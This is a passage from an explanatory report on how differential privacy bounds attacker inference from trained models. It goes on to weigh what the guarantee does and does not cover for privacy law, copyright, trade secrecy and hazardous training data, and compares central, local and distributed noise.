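At ε = 13.2, the bound from ε alone is above 99.99% in every row. The curve shows practically no protection for a yes-or-no fact and some for facts that are hard to guess, although a rise from 0.01% to 11% is still a thousandfold increase.

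The choice of baseline can make a risk look small. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the census release would raise an attacker's success rate by less than 0.001 percentage points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But an attacker who guesses that everyone is healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, so even publishing every diagnosis would add only 0.01 points. For an attacker trying to guess a specific fact with a baseline success rate of 1 in 10,000, a Gaussian curve that matches the 52-point figure allows success to rise to about 1%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a data holder could choose an unrealistically low baseline to make a release look safe.

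### What the attacker could have guessed anyway

Researchers have often measured risk by *reconstruction robustness*, a limit on the probability that an attacker rebuilds the target's record closely enough. Borja Balle and colleagues, who introduced the measure, proved that when δ = 0 this probability is at most e^ε times the baseline. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measure fails when the attacker knows something about the target.

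In one experiment, researchers trained models with DP-SGD on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The attacker knew 999 of the images and had to pick the last from eight candidates. When the attacker also knew which digit the missing image showed, the success rate exceeded a later, tighter version of the limit on the attacker's success. That limit was calculated from a baseline of one in eight, which is the chance of guessing correctly without the hint. The formula from Kulynych and colleagues avoids this problem only if the baseline is the success rate of an attacker who has the same hint but has not seen the model.

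Reconstruction robustness can also indicate a leak where there is none. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested an attack that predicts people's race from their other census answers, without using the output of any model trained on their data. It scored 0.81 on census records, and a similar attack on ethnicity in Texas hospital records scored 0.73. Both attacks rely on ordinary statistical inference, like working out that a smoker has a higher risk of cancer.

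Their replacement, *reconstruction advantage*, subtracts that kind of success. It is the attacker's success rate when the target's record is in the data, minus the success rate on the same target when a randomly drawn record takes its place. Both prediction attacks score 0. Whatever the attacker knows about the target,

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) · (1 − κ)

where κ is the chance that two records drawn at random are identical. A tighter limit applies if the attacker has no hint about the target and there are m equally likely records:

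advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + mδ)/(e^ε + m − 1) · (m − 1)/m

With ten candidates, ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the attacker's advantage over the 10% baseline is at most 35 percentage points, so the attacker succeeds at most 45% of the time. The older limit, e^ε times the baseline, is 74% here and reaches 100% at ε = 2.3.

Mechanisms with the same ε can also give different levels of protection. In optimal unary encoding, a relative of randomised response, each person sends one bit for each possible answer and sets the bit for the true answer to 1 only half the time. An attacker with no hint never gains an advantage of more than one half, however large ε becomes. In ordinary randomised response with many possible answers, the reported answer becomes almost certain to be true as ε grows.

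Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, study attackers who know less than all the other records and want to attack many people at once. If an attacker has a probability p of guessing one person's secret beforehand and δ = 0, then afterwards

success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

For one target, the formula is the same Bayesian odds calculation as before, and it again gives 45% for ten equally likely candidates at ε = 2. The new result is for groups. If people's records are independent, the number of people an attacker gets right is at most what one would expect from tossing a biased coin for each person, where the formula gives the chance of heads. A data holder can use this to estimate how many patients an attacker could expose, and with what confidence.

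The formula also shows how much depends on the secret. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the ε needed to keep the attacker's gain below 5% of the largest possible gain, even for the most guessable value:

| Secret in the training text | Largest ε that protects it |
|---|---|
| A random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| A person's name in an email | 2.37 |
| A nine-digit password that people choose themselves | 0.25 |

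Random numbers need little protection because they are hard to guess. Testers who plant random numbers in a training set and fail to extract them may therefore overestimate how well the model protects names and passwords, which are easier to guess. At ε = 10, differential privacy still allows an attacker to become nearly certain that a training record contains the most popular password.

Real attacks still fall short of these limits. In one test, Swanberg and colleagues published noisy tables about 100 simulated people at ε = 1 and tried to recover each person's sex. Guessing from other known attributes was correct for 56% of people and the attack was correct for 65%, while the limit was 84%. They think the gap exists mainly because the attacks are poor at combining prior knowledge with noisy outputs, so better attacks might narrow it.

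### Is a large epsilon safe against realistic attackers?

Lowy and colleagues argue that a large ε can protect people in practice because attackers rarely know all the other records. They assume the attacker knows only the larger group from which the data holder drew the records at random. In the hospital example, this would be an insurer that has a list of 20,000 residents but doesn't know which half are patients. The insurer cannot tell whether a slightly higher count comes from Elena or from another patient, so its uncertainty about the other records acts as extra noise.

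For an attacker who is unsure what the file contains, protection can be measured by the ratio between an output's probabilities with and without the target, averaged over all the files the attacker considers possible. Consider a mechanism that chooses an option from a list at random, favouring those that fit the data best. For certain groups of records, this mechanism with ε = 7.5 protects against such an attacker as well as ε = 0.1 does against the worst-case one, so the attacker guesses correctly whether the target is in the file at most 52.5% of the time.

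But the benefit depends heavily on the data. In one simulation, an ε of about 28.5 fell to 2.14 for the less informed attacker. Lowy and colleagues call this a meaningful guarantee, but an attacker could still be right 89% of the time at that level. Their simulations used files of only six records for this mechanism and 100 for Gaussian noise, and they expect the benefit to grow with larger files. It is greatest when people's records resemble one another, and Elena's record is unlike anyone else's.

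One objection is that this argument gives up the main reason for using differential privacy. The hospital chose it to avoid having to guess what insurers know, and it would have to guess again if the guarantee depended on their ignorance. Netflix's confidence in its anonymised ratings also rested on what outsiders were unlikely to know. Lowy and colleagues concede much of this, and they don't recommend their measure as a substitute for differential privacy because an attacker's uncertainty may shrink as other organisations publish more data. For the same reason, the measure lacks the composition rule that lets a data holder add up privacy losses.

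Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, analysed a case close to the hospital's, in which an institution shares its model but never its data. They assume that the attacker never sees the record whose presence is in question, and prove that such an attacker makes more errors than a worst-case attacker. This result no longer applies if the attacker obtains that record, as the insurer did when it got Elena's file from another source. Kaissis and colleagues suggest publishing both the worst-case risk and the risk under realistic conditions.

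That is a sensible way to report risk, but a hospital that publishes the weights should use the worst-case figure to decide how much noise to add, because it can never recall the file and attackers may learn more in the following decades. A hospital that keeps the model on its own server, limits the number of queries and can switch it off can better justify assuming a realistic attacker. In either case, the trade-off curve gives a less pessimistic figure than ε without assuming a weaker attacker.

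### Whose data does the guarantee cover?

Every ε in this section applies to one *privacy unit*, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of about 770 words. VaultGemma's guarantee is ε = 2 for one sequence, so under the group-privacy rule a person whose blog fills five sequences has a guarantee of ε = 10. For 13 or more sequences, the rule gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. A sharper analysis would give a somewhat stronger guarantee, but it would still weaken with each additional sequence.

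Repeated secrets cause the same problem. If a thousand web pages contain someone's phone number, removing one sequence leaves 999 copies, and the model can learn the number as it learns any other common fact. The guarantee still holds for each sequence, but it doesn't protect the number.

The usual remedy is to make the person the unit of protection. *User-level* privacy, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines it, compares datasets that differ by all the records with one user's identifier. A hospital with one row per visit could sample patients instead of visits and clip each patient's combined gradient. It would then need more noise for the same ε, because it has fewer patients than visits.

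Guaranteeing protection for each person requires the data holder to know which records belong to whom. Web text has no reliable identifiers, and Kulynych and colleagues say that protecting individuals in it is often infeasible because someone's sensitive information can appear in many documents in different forms. Their risk limits for a model trained on web documents therefore apply to each document rather than each person.

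Even with a perfect identifier, the guarantee doesn't cover what other people's records reveal about a person, as with the patient who infected her neighbour. For the same reason, a guarantee for each programmer wouldn't protect a company password that 50 programmers had pasted into their code. The company would have to find and delete the password before training.

### Hiding a diagnosis takes more than hiding a patient

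The protection a given ε provides also depends on which version of "neighbouring" is used. Most software for private training, including Opacus, calculates ε for adding or removing a record. Pillutla and colleagues explain that this version is popular partly because it matches a natural promise to someone who wants to opt out of training, and partly because it suits the analysis of Poisson sampling. But if the hospital wants to hide only Elena's diagnosis, and not the fact that she was a patient, it needs the replacement version.

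In *Beyond Membership* (2025, accepted for ICLR 2026), Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the usual ε overstates this protection. Suppose a simple model computes a weighted sum of Elena's test results x, turns it into a probability, and gives her a 50% chance of having the condition. The gradient for her record is −0.5x if her diagnosis is "ill" and +0.5x if it is "healthy". If both are longer than the clipping limit C, the program shortens them to length C, but they still point in opposite directions. Removing her record therefore changes the sum of the gradients by C, while changing her diagnosis changes it by 2C, and the noise is the same in both cases.

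For the hospital, calculating ε directly with δ kept at 10⁻⁵ gives about 2.0 for Elena's diagnosis, compared with 0.95 for her presence in the training data. The earlier table of guessing limits still holds, because each limit is based on comparing the model with one trained without her record.

Pradhan and colleagues tested this by attacking their own models. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 photographs, training 2,500 copies for each test. Half the copies used a chosen record and half used a substitute, which in some tests was the same photograph with a wrong label. When each batch included a large share of the records, the measured leakage exceeded the add-or-remove ε but stayed within the replacement ε.

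The result was weaker for a network trained from scratch on shopping records. In that case, substitute records leaked less than the add-or-remove ε allows, and only gradients that the researchers inserted directly into training exceeded that limit. But organisations with little private data usually fine-tune, so the more worrying fine-tuning result applies to them.

### NIST's advice on judging a claim

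*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST Special Publication 800-226, is the US government's main guidance on the subject. NIST published a draft in December 2023 and completed the guidelines in March 2025. They are meant to help buyers assess vendors' promises, and NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database.

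NIST's draft guidance arranges the questions about a differential privacy guarantee as a pyramid with ε at the top. According to Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023), the middle covers the algorithms and whether they are correct, and the base covers how the organisation collects data, who has access to it and whom the organisation trusts. A small ε provides little protection if a lower level fails.

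If the hospital advertises ε = 0.95, a buyer should first ask for the δ (here 10⁻⁵), the privacy unit (one patient) and the version of "neighbouring" (add-or-remove). At the middle of the pyramid, the buyer would ask about the code, including whether it used Poisson sampling, since a fixed order would give ε = 13.2. The hospital should also disclose how many training runs it used to choose its settings. At the base, the buyer would ask who can read the original records and whether the hospital needed to collect all of them. In slides on the draft, NIST also warns that noise affects small groups more and that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect records on a hacked server.

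## Why do organisations keep training data private, and which of their reasons does differential privacy answer?

An organisation usually has several reasons for keeping its training data private. Privacy law may restrict the records, other people may own the text, competitors may want the collection, and some of the contents may be dangerous. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the published result, so it addresses these concerns only to the extent that they are about individual records.

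### Personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data, including sharing it. For health records, it also needs an exemption. US hospitals work under the Privacy Rule of the health law HIPAA, which does not restrict records that no longer identify patients. To meet that standard, a hospital can delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most of the postcode and every date more exact than a year. Or it can have a qualified expert conclude that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small and document the reasons.

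The first way does not work for a file of model weights, which has no columns to delete. The second suits differential privacy better because ε and δ quantify the risk, but the rule contains no figure to compare them with.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information, so clinics could download an anonymous model without taking on any duties towards the hospital's patients. If the model isn't anonymous, every clinic that runs it is processing those patients' data.

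In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy regulators agree common positions, when a trained model counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous and tells regulators to decide case by case. For every person in the training data, the chance that someone could extract their data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the chance that answers to queries would reveal it, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the organisation that trained it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only employees can reach.

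The board lists differential privacy among the training methods that regulators should look for, but adds that the presence or absence of any one item on its list does not settle the matter. It also says that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks, which is the usual argument for wanting a proof. It wants regulators to check that the developer built the model as planned, for example by reading reports of code reviews. A hospital that shuffled its records but reported the ε for Poisson sampling might fail that check.

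The Opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". At the hospital's ε of 0.95, an attacker who starts with a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing a fact about Elena ends with at most about three in 10,000, which seems insignificant on any reading. For a yes-or-no fact, the chance can rise from 50% to 60%, and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that is insignificant. A fixed batch order would give an ε of 13.2, at which a yes-or-no fact has practically no protection, yet the hospital could truthfully call either model differentially private.

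### Isolation, linkage and inference

In July 2026 the board adopted a draft of more detailed guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and opened it to public consultation, so the text may change. It describes three tests for a release:

- *No Record Isolation*: the release contains no combination of values that belongs to only one person.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can match a person's information in the release with information about the same person from elsewhere.
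- *No Inference*: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the release.

A data holder can safely treat a release as anonymous if it passes all three tests. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

The Netflix ratings would fail the isolation test because almost every subscriber's row was unique. Model weights have no rows, so an attacker cannot search them directly for a unique combination of values. The attacker could still use the model to work out a description that fits only one patient, but the hospital's trade-off curve limits how much the model can help.

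The board warns that data holders find it hard to tell whether noise makes data inaccurate enough to prevent linkage, and it cites the attack on the Netflix data. That warning applies to noise whose amount somebody chose by judgement. The noise in a differentially private mechanism comes with a proof that holds whatever data the attacker uses for matching, including files that don't exist yet. The board expects re-identification to get easier, partly through AI agents, and advises data holders to reassess the risk from time to time. The limit that ε sets doesn't weaken over time, although a later check might find a mistake in the code or the accounting.

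The inference test is the closest to the mathematics of differential privacy. Suppose an analyst uses a release to infer something about John Smith, and nobody can trace how. The board suggests producing the release twice, once from the full data and once without John Smith's data. If the inference works in the same way both times, it comes from the population at large and doesn't count against the release. This is the comparison between neighbouring datasets, in the add-or-remove version. The study that links smoking to cancer passes this test, and the board gives a similar example of a bank that learns from past loans which kinds of borrower tend to default and applies this to a new applicant.

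But differential privacy allows the two runs to differ slightly, and the board's wording doesn't specify by how much. In a footnote, the board suggests that the difference should matter if someone could act on it. An insurer whose estimate of the probability of Elena's diagnosis rises from 50% to 60% might well charge her more. The hospital could limit the difference further by choosing a smaller ε, but that would reduce accuracy.

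The board may also define a person's record more broadly than the hospital does. Its definition includes every value in the data known to relate to that person, and one piece of information can belong to several people's records. If the notes of Elena's mother mention the disorder that Elena inherited, removing all data about Elena means removing that sentence too. A guarantee that treats each patient as one row covers only Elena's row. The mismatch is much larger for models trained on web text, such as VaultGemma, because one person's data may be spread over hundreds of pages.

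In another of the board's examples, a manager receives the results of an "anonymous" staff survey as totals. Everyone in the team took part and nobody gave a score above 3, so the manager knows that each member is critical of the company. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, the manager couldn't tell a true count of zero from a count of one or two, which gives each employee some protection. But the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, which makes the survey nearly useless for a team of ten.

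The board treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so a low average risk isn't enough. An attack that works against only one person still succeeds if the attacker can tell which result to trust. Differential privacy suits this rule because the same ε applies to everyone in the dataset. It also rules out a mechanism that publishes one random patient's record, even though that mechanism would pass any test of average risk.

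A data holder can apply the tests in two ways. The *contextual approach* considers what each relevant party could actually do. The *simplified approach* ignores differences between the parties, which is more cautious than the law requires but easier to defend. A worst-case ε fits the simplified approach. A company that justifies a large ε by arguing that real attackers know little would need the contextual approach. For that approach, the board recommends safety margins, cautions against relying on attackers' lack of motive, and says that a ban in a contract is not equivalent to a ban in law. If anyone can download a model's weights, almost anyone could be a relevant party.

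Even a perfect score on all three tests wouldn't make the training lawful. Turning personal data into anonymous data is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal ground for it. The hospital also still has all the usual duties for the original file it holds. In its 2024 Opinion, the EDPB considers a developer that trained a model on personal data unlawfully and then made the model anonymous. If the developer can demonstrate the anonymity, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect that operation. Otherwise, a clinic that adopts someone else's model has to make appropriate checks that the developer built it lawfully, so a sound guarantee could spare hundreds of clinics those checks.

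Differential privacy answers the need to protect personal data better than other reasons for keeping training data private, at least when the release has a small ε and each person contributes one record.

### Copyright and licences

A developer that scrapes the web or licenses a publisher's archive doesn't own the text. Copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce and distribute a work, with exceptions such as *fair use*, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues see compelling arguments that fair use might cover copying for training, citing the court decisions that let Google scan millions of library books for a search index.

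Those decisions don't help much with publishing the training set, because Google didn't hand out the books, whereas a developer that posted its collection would be distributing complete copies. A licence typically adds a contract that lets the developer train on the text but not pass it on. Differential privacy changes none of this, because it concerns the output of the computation, and the obstacle here is the right to distribute the training data.

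It does bear on a second copyright risk, that the model reproduces a work in its answers, as several commercial models did with the first Harry Potter novel. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a condition designed for this purpose, called *near access-freeness*. For each copyrighted work C, imagine a "safe" model that never had access to C. The real model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x,

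Pr[p copies C on prompt x] ≤ 2ᵏ · Pr[the safe model copies C on prompt x]

The safe model could reproduce a long passage only by chance, so the probability that it does is tiny, and it stays tiny when multiplied by 2ᵏ for a modest k. The model is more likely to reproduce a short poem by chance, so a poem needs a smaller k than a novel.

To build such a model, a developer can split the training works into two halves, so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves. For every possible output y, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities and scales the results up to add to 1:

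p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

Z is the sum of all the smaller probabilities. Suppose q₁ has memorised a page of a novel and gives it a probability of 40%, while q₂ was not trained on the novel and gives the page a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The combined model starts from the smaller probability, 10⁻⁴⁰. If the two models otherwise agree fairly well, so that Z is 0.5, dividing by Z doubles the page's probability to 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, and k is 1.

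Differential privacy and near access-freeness both compare a model with one trained without a particular item, but near access-freeness is a much weaker condition. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could store its whole training set in its weights, which would violate differential privacy completely, and still be near access-free as long as it never outputs anything similar to a protected work. Their method needs no added noise, and they justify the weaker condition by the difference in harm. Leaking the single bit that records Elena's diagnosis could lose her a job, but leaking one bit of a novel does not infringe its copyright.

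Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that the weaker condition can fail to prevent copying. In one example, a training algorithm stores every work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and a user asks for a poem by describing its ideas. The model q₁, trained on the half of the data that contains the poem, returns it with probability 1. The model q₂, which has no entry for the poem, returns it with probability, say, 10⁻⁴⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁴⁰ for the poem and zero for every other output, so Z is 10⁻⁴⁰, and dividing by Z gives the poem a probability of 1. The value of k for this prompt is about 133 bits, so the inequality holds even though the combined model always returns the poem.

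In Cohen's second construction, k is small for every prompt, but each answer can still leak up to k bits of the training data, and a user who asks often enough can reconstruct the whole dataset. Near access-freeness does not protect against repeated prompting. Differential privacy does, however many prompts the user sends, because the weights satisfy the guarantee and every conversation with the model is post-processing.

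Cohen's own definition starts from the user. Engineers who want to make a compatible product without copying it sometimes work in a "clean room", where they have a description of the original but never see it. Let β be the chance that a user would produce a copy of some protected work even with a model that had never had access to it. Cohen proves that if the developer trained with differential privacy, the user's real chance of copying is at most about

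e^ε · β · N

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data give access to. The factor e^ε comes from comparing the real model with one trained without a particular work, and N comes from adding up the risk over all the works. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, a person who accepts a 10% risk in a wedding toast needs β to be about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts only one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (The paper's own examples, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are looser than its formula gives.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user might achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the formula could just about cover the toast. The novelist would do better to write without the model.

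The theorem also requires what Cohen calls a *golden* dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. The data can include the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. Web text falls far short of this standard because it contains many quotations from famous novels, along with fan fiction and pirated copies. By the group-privacy rule, 20 copies of a passage at ε = 2 can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁴⁰, which is no protection. Cohen accepts that developers can't realistically clean enough text this way to train a large general-purpose model. It might work for a smaller collection, such as a picture library with a record of every image's origin.

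Elkin-Koren and colleagues raise a more basic legal objection, that stability conditions of this kind protect both too much and too little. Copyright leaves facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use, and it permits parody, quotation and research, because its purpose is to encourage new work. Differential privacy, however, limits every kind of influence a work has on the model. VaultGemma, for example, hardly learns a fact that appears in only one training sequence, though nobody owns the fact. Such conditions also protect too little, because leaving book B out of the training data does not stop a model from copying it through an essay C that quotes B at length.

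Cohen reports an argument by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that near access-freeness gets the law wrong, because someone who copied a work has no defence in saying that they could have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen replies to Elkin-Koren and colleagues that nobody was trying to reduce copyright to privacy, and that a proof can limit a risk without deciding a lawsuit. These arguments can both be right. The owner of a book must show that the developer had access to it and that the output is substantially similar to it. A developer that trains on the book with differential privacy has had access, whatever ε is, so the proof is evidence only about similarity. That evidence is good for a work that appears once in the data, but weak for the famous and widely copied works that are most likely to end up in court.

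### Commercial secrecy

AI companies also treat their training sets as trade secrets. Good data take time and money to find, and a rival could learn from the list of sources, their proportions and the filtering rules.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers don't have to list individual works.

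xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued the state in December 2025. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that its terms are too vague, and that it takes trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial account of its sources, the company says, could tell rivals what data to collect.

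California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers added, in a brief supporting the state, that keeping training data secret can hide personal information, illegal material or test questions that inflate a model's scores. The advocacy group CAIDP, which joined that brief, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from others.

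In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law during the case, so a ruling won't settle the constitutional claims.

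The summaries published so far are very broad. Popular AI reports that OpenAI lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data in its summary, and says that collection began around 2018. xAI's summary is similar. An illustrator couldn't learn from either one whether a particular drawing was in the training set. That makes it hard to see what a rival gains from them or how consumers could use them to choose between products.

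The EU has a comparable rule in its AI Act. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They fill in a European Commission template, naming the main public datasets and listing the web domains that supplied the most text. According to the Act's recitals, the summary should respect trade secrets. As in California, providers don't have to list individual works.

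Differential privacy would do very little for xAI in this dispute, because it hides whether any one record was in the data, whereas xAI wants to hide which collections it used. With the hospital's settings, an attacker can do little better than guess whether one patient's record was there. For 20 patients from the same clinic, the group-privacy rule no longer rules out an attacker whose false-positive and false-negative rates are both only 0.6%. A newspaper archive or forum might supply millions of records, and its subjects and style would show up in the model's answers, as the developer intends.

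Differential privacy does not stop a rival from using what the model learned from the data. A competitor can ask the model millions of questions and train another model on the answers. The post-processing rule guarantees that the copy still protects the people in the original training data, but it does not protect the model's owner. The owner can only rely on a contract, limits on the number of queries, or keeping the model private.

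A company can publish the California summary without meaningfully weakening a differential privacy guarantee. Strictly, an exact count of training records is a separate release and fails the add-or-remove definition, but the law accepts ranges and estimates for collections that keep changing, so a company with such a collection can publish a noisy count instead.

### Security and hazardous content

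Some organisations keep training data private because the files themselves are dangerous. An antivirus company can't post its archive of live malware, but it can share a detector trained on the archive. Publishing the model instead of the files removes most of that danger, with or without differential privacy.

Differential privacy doesn't reliably protect dangerous information that appears in many records. Suppose a government laboratory uses it to fine-tune a language model on its reports, and one report names an informant. If the name appears nowhere else and the privacy unit is a whole report, a small ε makes it unlikely that the model will reveal the name. But if 500 of the reports describe how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the guarantee for one report gives no useful protection for all 500 together, and the model can learn the method because private training preserves common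 patterns. The algorithm doesn't distinguish harmful facts from harmless ones. To keep people from getting harmful information from the model, a developer has to remove it from the data before training or control who can use the model.

Differential privacy can hide each person's contribution to an aggregate statistic and still reveal sensitive facts about the group. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan. The map combined the routes of many users and named none of them. Noise large enough to hide any one soldier's run would have left the perimeter of a base visible, because many soldiers ran around it and hardly anyone else nearby used the app.

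A bank keeps the past cases it uses to train a fraud detector secret partly to protect customers, and differential privacy can do that in a published detector. The bank also wants to stop criminals from learning which transactions look suspicious. Differential privacy doesn't hide those patterns, because they occur in thousands of cases. Anyone with the detector's weights can test a planned fraud on it as often as they like.

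### Developers that publish their training data

Some developers can choose whether to keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the weights and code. This made the experiments on detecting and recovering OLMo 2's training data possible. The institute doesn't depend on selling access to a better model than its rivals', so it has less to lose by showing them how it trains its models. The published web text still contains personal information and copyrighted material.

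Developers can deal with copyright through their choice of text. In June 2025 a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. The group trained two seven-billion-weight models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. The Llama models were well behind the best models of 2025, but the result shows that a developer can train a usable model on text it is free to share.

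The hospital has no such option, because no collection of patients' notes is free to share in the same way. It has to withhold its file whatever it thinks about openness. Of the organisations here, it also has the most to gain from differential privacy, since its main reason for secrecy is the harm a release could do to individual people.

| Reason for withholding the data | What differential privacy gives | What it leaves open |
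|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | A limit on what a release reveals through any one person's record, close to the EDPB's with-and-without comparison | Which ε regulators will accept, the legal ground for training, and people whose data are spread over several records |
| Copyright and licences | A low chance that the model copies a work that appears only once in the data | The right to hold or pass on the works, and works that exist in many copies |
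| Commercial secrecy | Uncertainty about whether any one record was in the collection | The sources, their proportions, and rivals who train on the model's answers |
| Security and hazardous content | Protection for a secret that appears in one record | Dangerous facts and patterns that many records share |

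## What can be released or computed when the data cannot be shared?

An organisation that cannot share its records can still publish a trained model, a synthetic dataset or answers to individual queries. It can also train a shared model with other organisations. These methods add noise at different stages, and people have to trust whoever holds their data before the noise is added.

### Who adds the noise

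So far, the hospital has used the *central* form of differential privacy, in which a trusted data holder sees every record and adds noise to the result. In the *local* form, each person randomises their own record before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey, so nobody has to trust the collector. In the *distributed* form, each person adds a little noise and disguises their contribution so that the collector learns only the noisy total.

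Suppose the hospital wants to count how many of its 10,000 patients have the heart condition, with ε = 1. In the local form, each patient's phone sends the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. After the hospital corrects for the false answers, its estimate has a standard deviation of 96 patients. In the central form, the hospital counts exactly and adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 patients.

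The local count is so much less accurate because each phone has to randomize its own report enough to hide its owner's data. The total therefore contains 10,000 separate errors, which partly cancel, but their combined size still grows with the square root of the number of people.

| Form | Who sees the true answers | Error for 10,000 patients | Error for a million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The hospital | 1.4 | 1.4 |
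| Distributed (δ = 10⁻⁶) | Nobody, if the parties that add up the answers don't collude | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Local | Nobody | 96 | 960 |

As a share of all patients, the local error falls from about 1% to 0.1% in the larger group. But a local survey would need about 46 million people to match the relative error of the central count of 10,000. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2024) note in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* that this limit on local methods is provable, so a better way of flipping answers won't remove it.

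In the distributed form, each phone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.042. The combined noise from all the phones has a standard deviation of 4.2, but one phone's noise is far too small to hide one person's answer, so the phones can't send their noisy answers directly to the hospital. Talwar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, propose *secret sharing* between two servers. Leaving the noise aside, suppose Elena's phone has to report a 1. It picks a random number below a million, such as 731,204, and sends it to the first server. It sends 268,797 to the second. Each number alone is random and reveals nothing about her answer. Together they add up to 1,000,001, which becomes 1 when the servers drop the million. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the phones, and the count can be found only by combining the two totals.

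This works as long as at least one server is honest. In Apple's design, only a random selection of phones contributes, and the servers can't tell which ones. In typical settings, this secrecy lowers ε from about 100 to about 1, for the same reason that random batches help in DP-SGD.

### Releasing the weights

The hospital can train its diagnostic model with DP-SGD and publish the weights. This method works for small models and has also worked for VaultGemma, which has a billion weights. Anyone can then use the published weights indefinitely without further privacy loss.

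However, the guarantee covers only one model. If the hospital later trains nine more models for other diseases with the same settings, the total ε rises from 0.95 to about 3.3. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares private training with adding noise to the data or to each prediction. Adding noise to the data covers every later use, but it is the hardest of the three to do well, because the hospital can't know what people will want from the data.

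### Why invented records are not automatically private

A synthetic dataset can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the real data, even though none of its rows belongs to a real person. In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested five programs that generate synthetic tables, three without differential privacy and two with it. Their attacker saw only the synthetic table and had to decide whether a chosen person's record had been in the real one. Without differential privacy, the attacker could do this with high confidence for unusual people. Differential privacy protected those people but made the data much less useful. Some existing implementations of the private programs also did not meet their privacy guarantee and left certain records exposed.

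Later generators have not solved the problem. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to attack *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records. The organisers trained the models on 20,000-record samples of a Czech bank's transactions. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the best attack identified 25% of the training records using only the synthetic table and 46% with access to the model. Guessing would have identified 10%.

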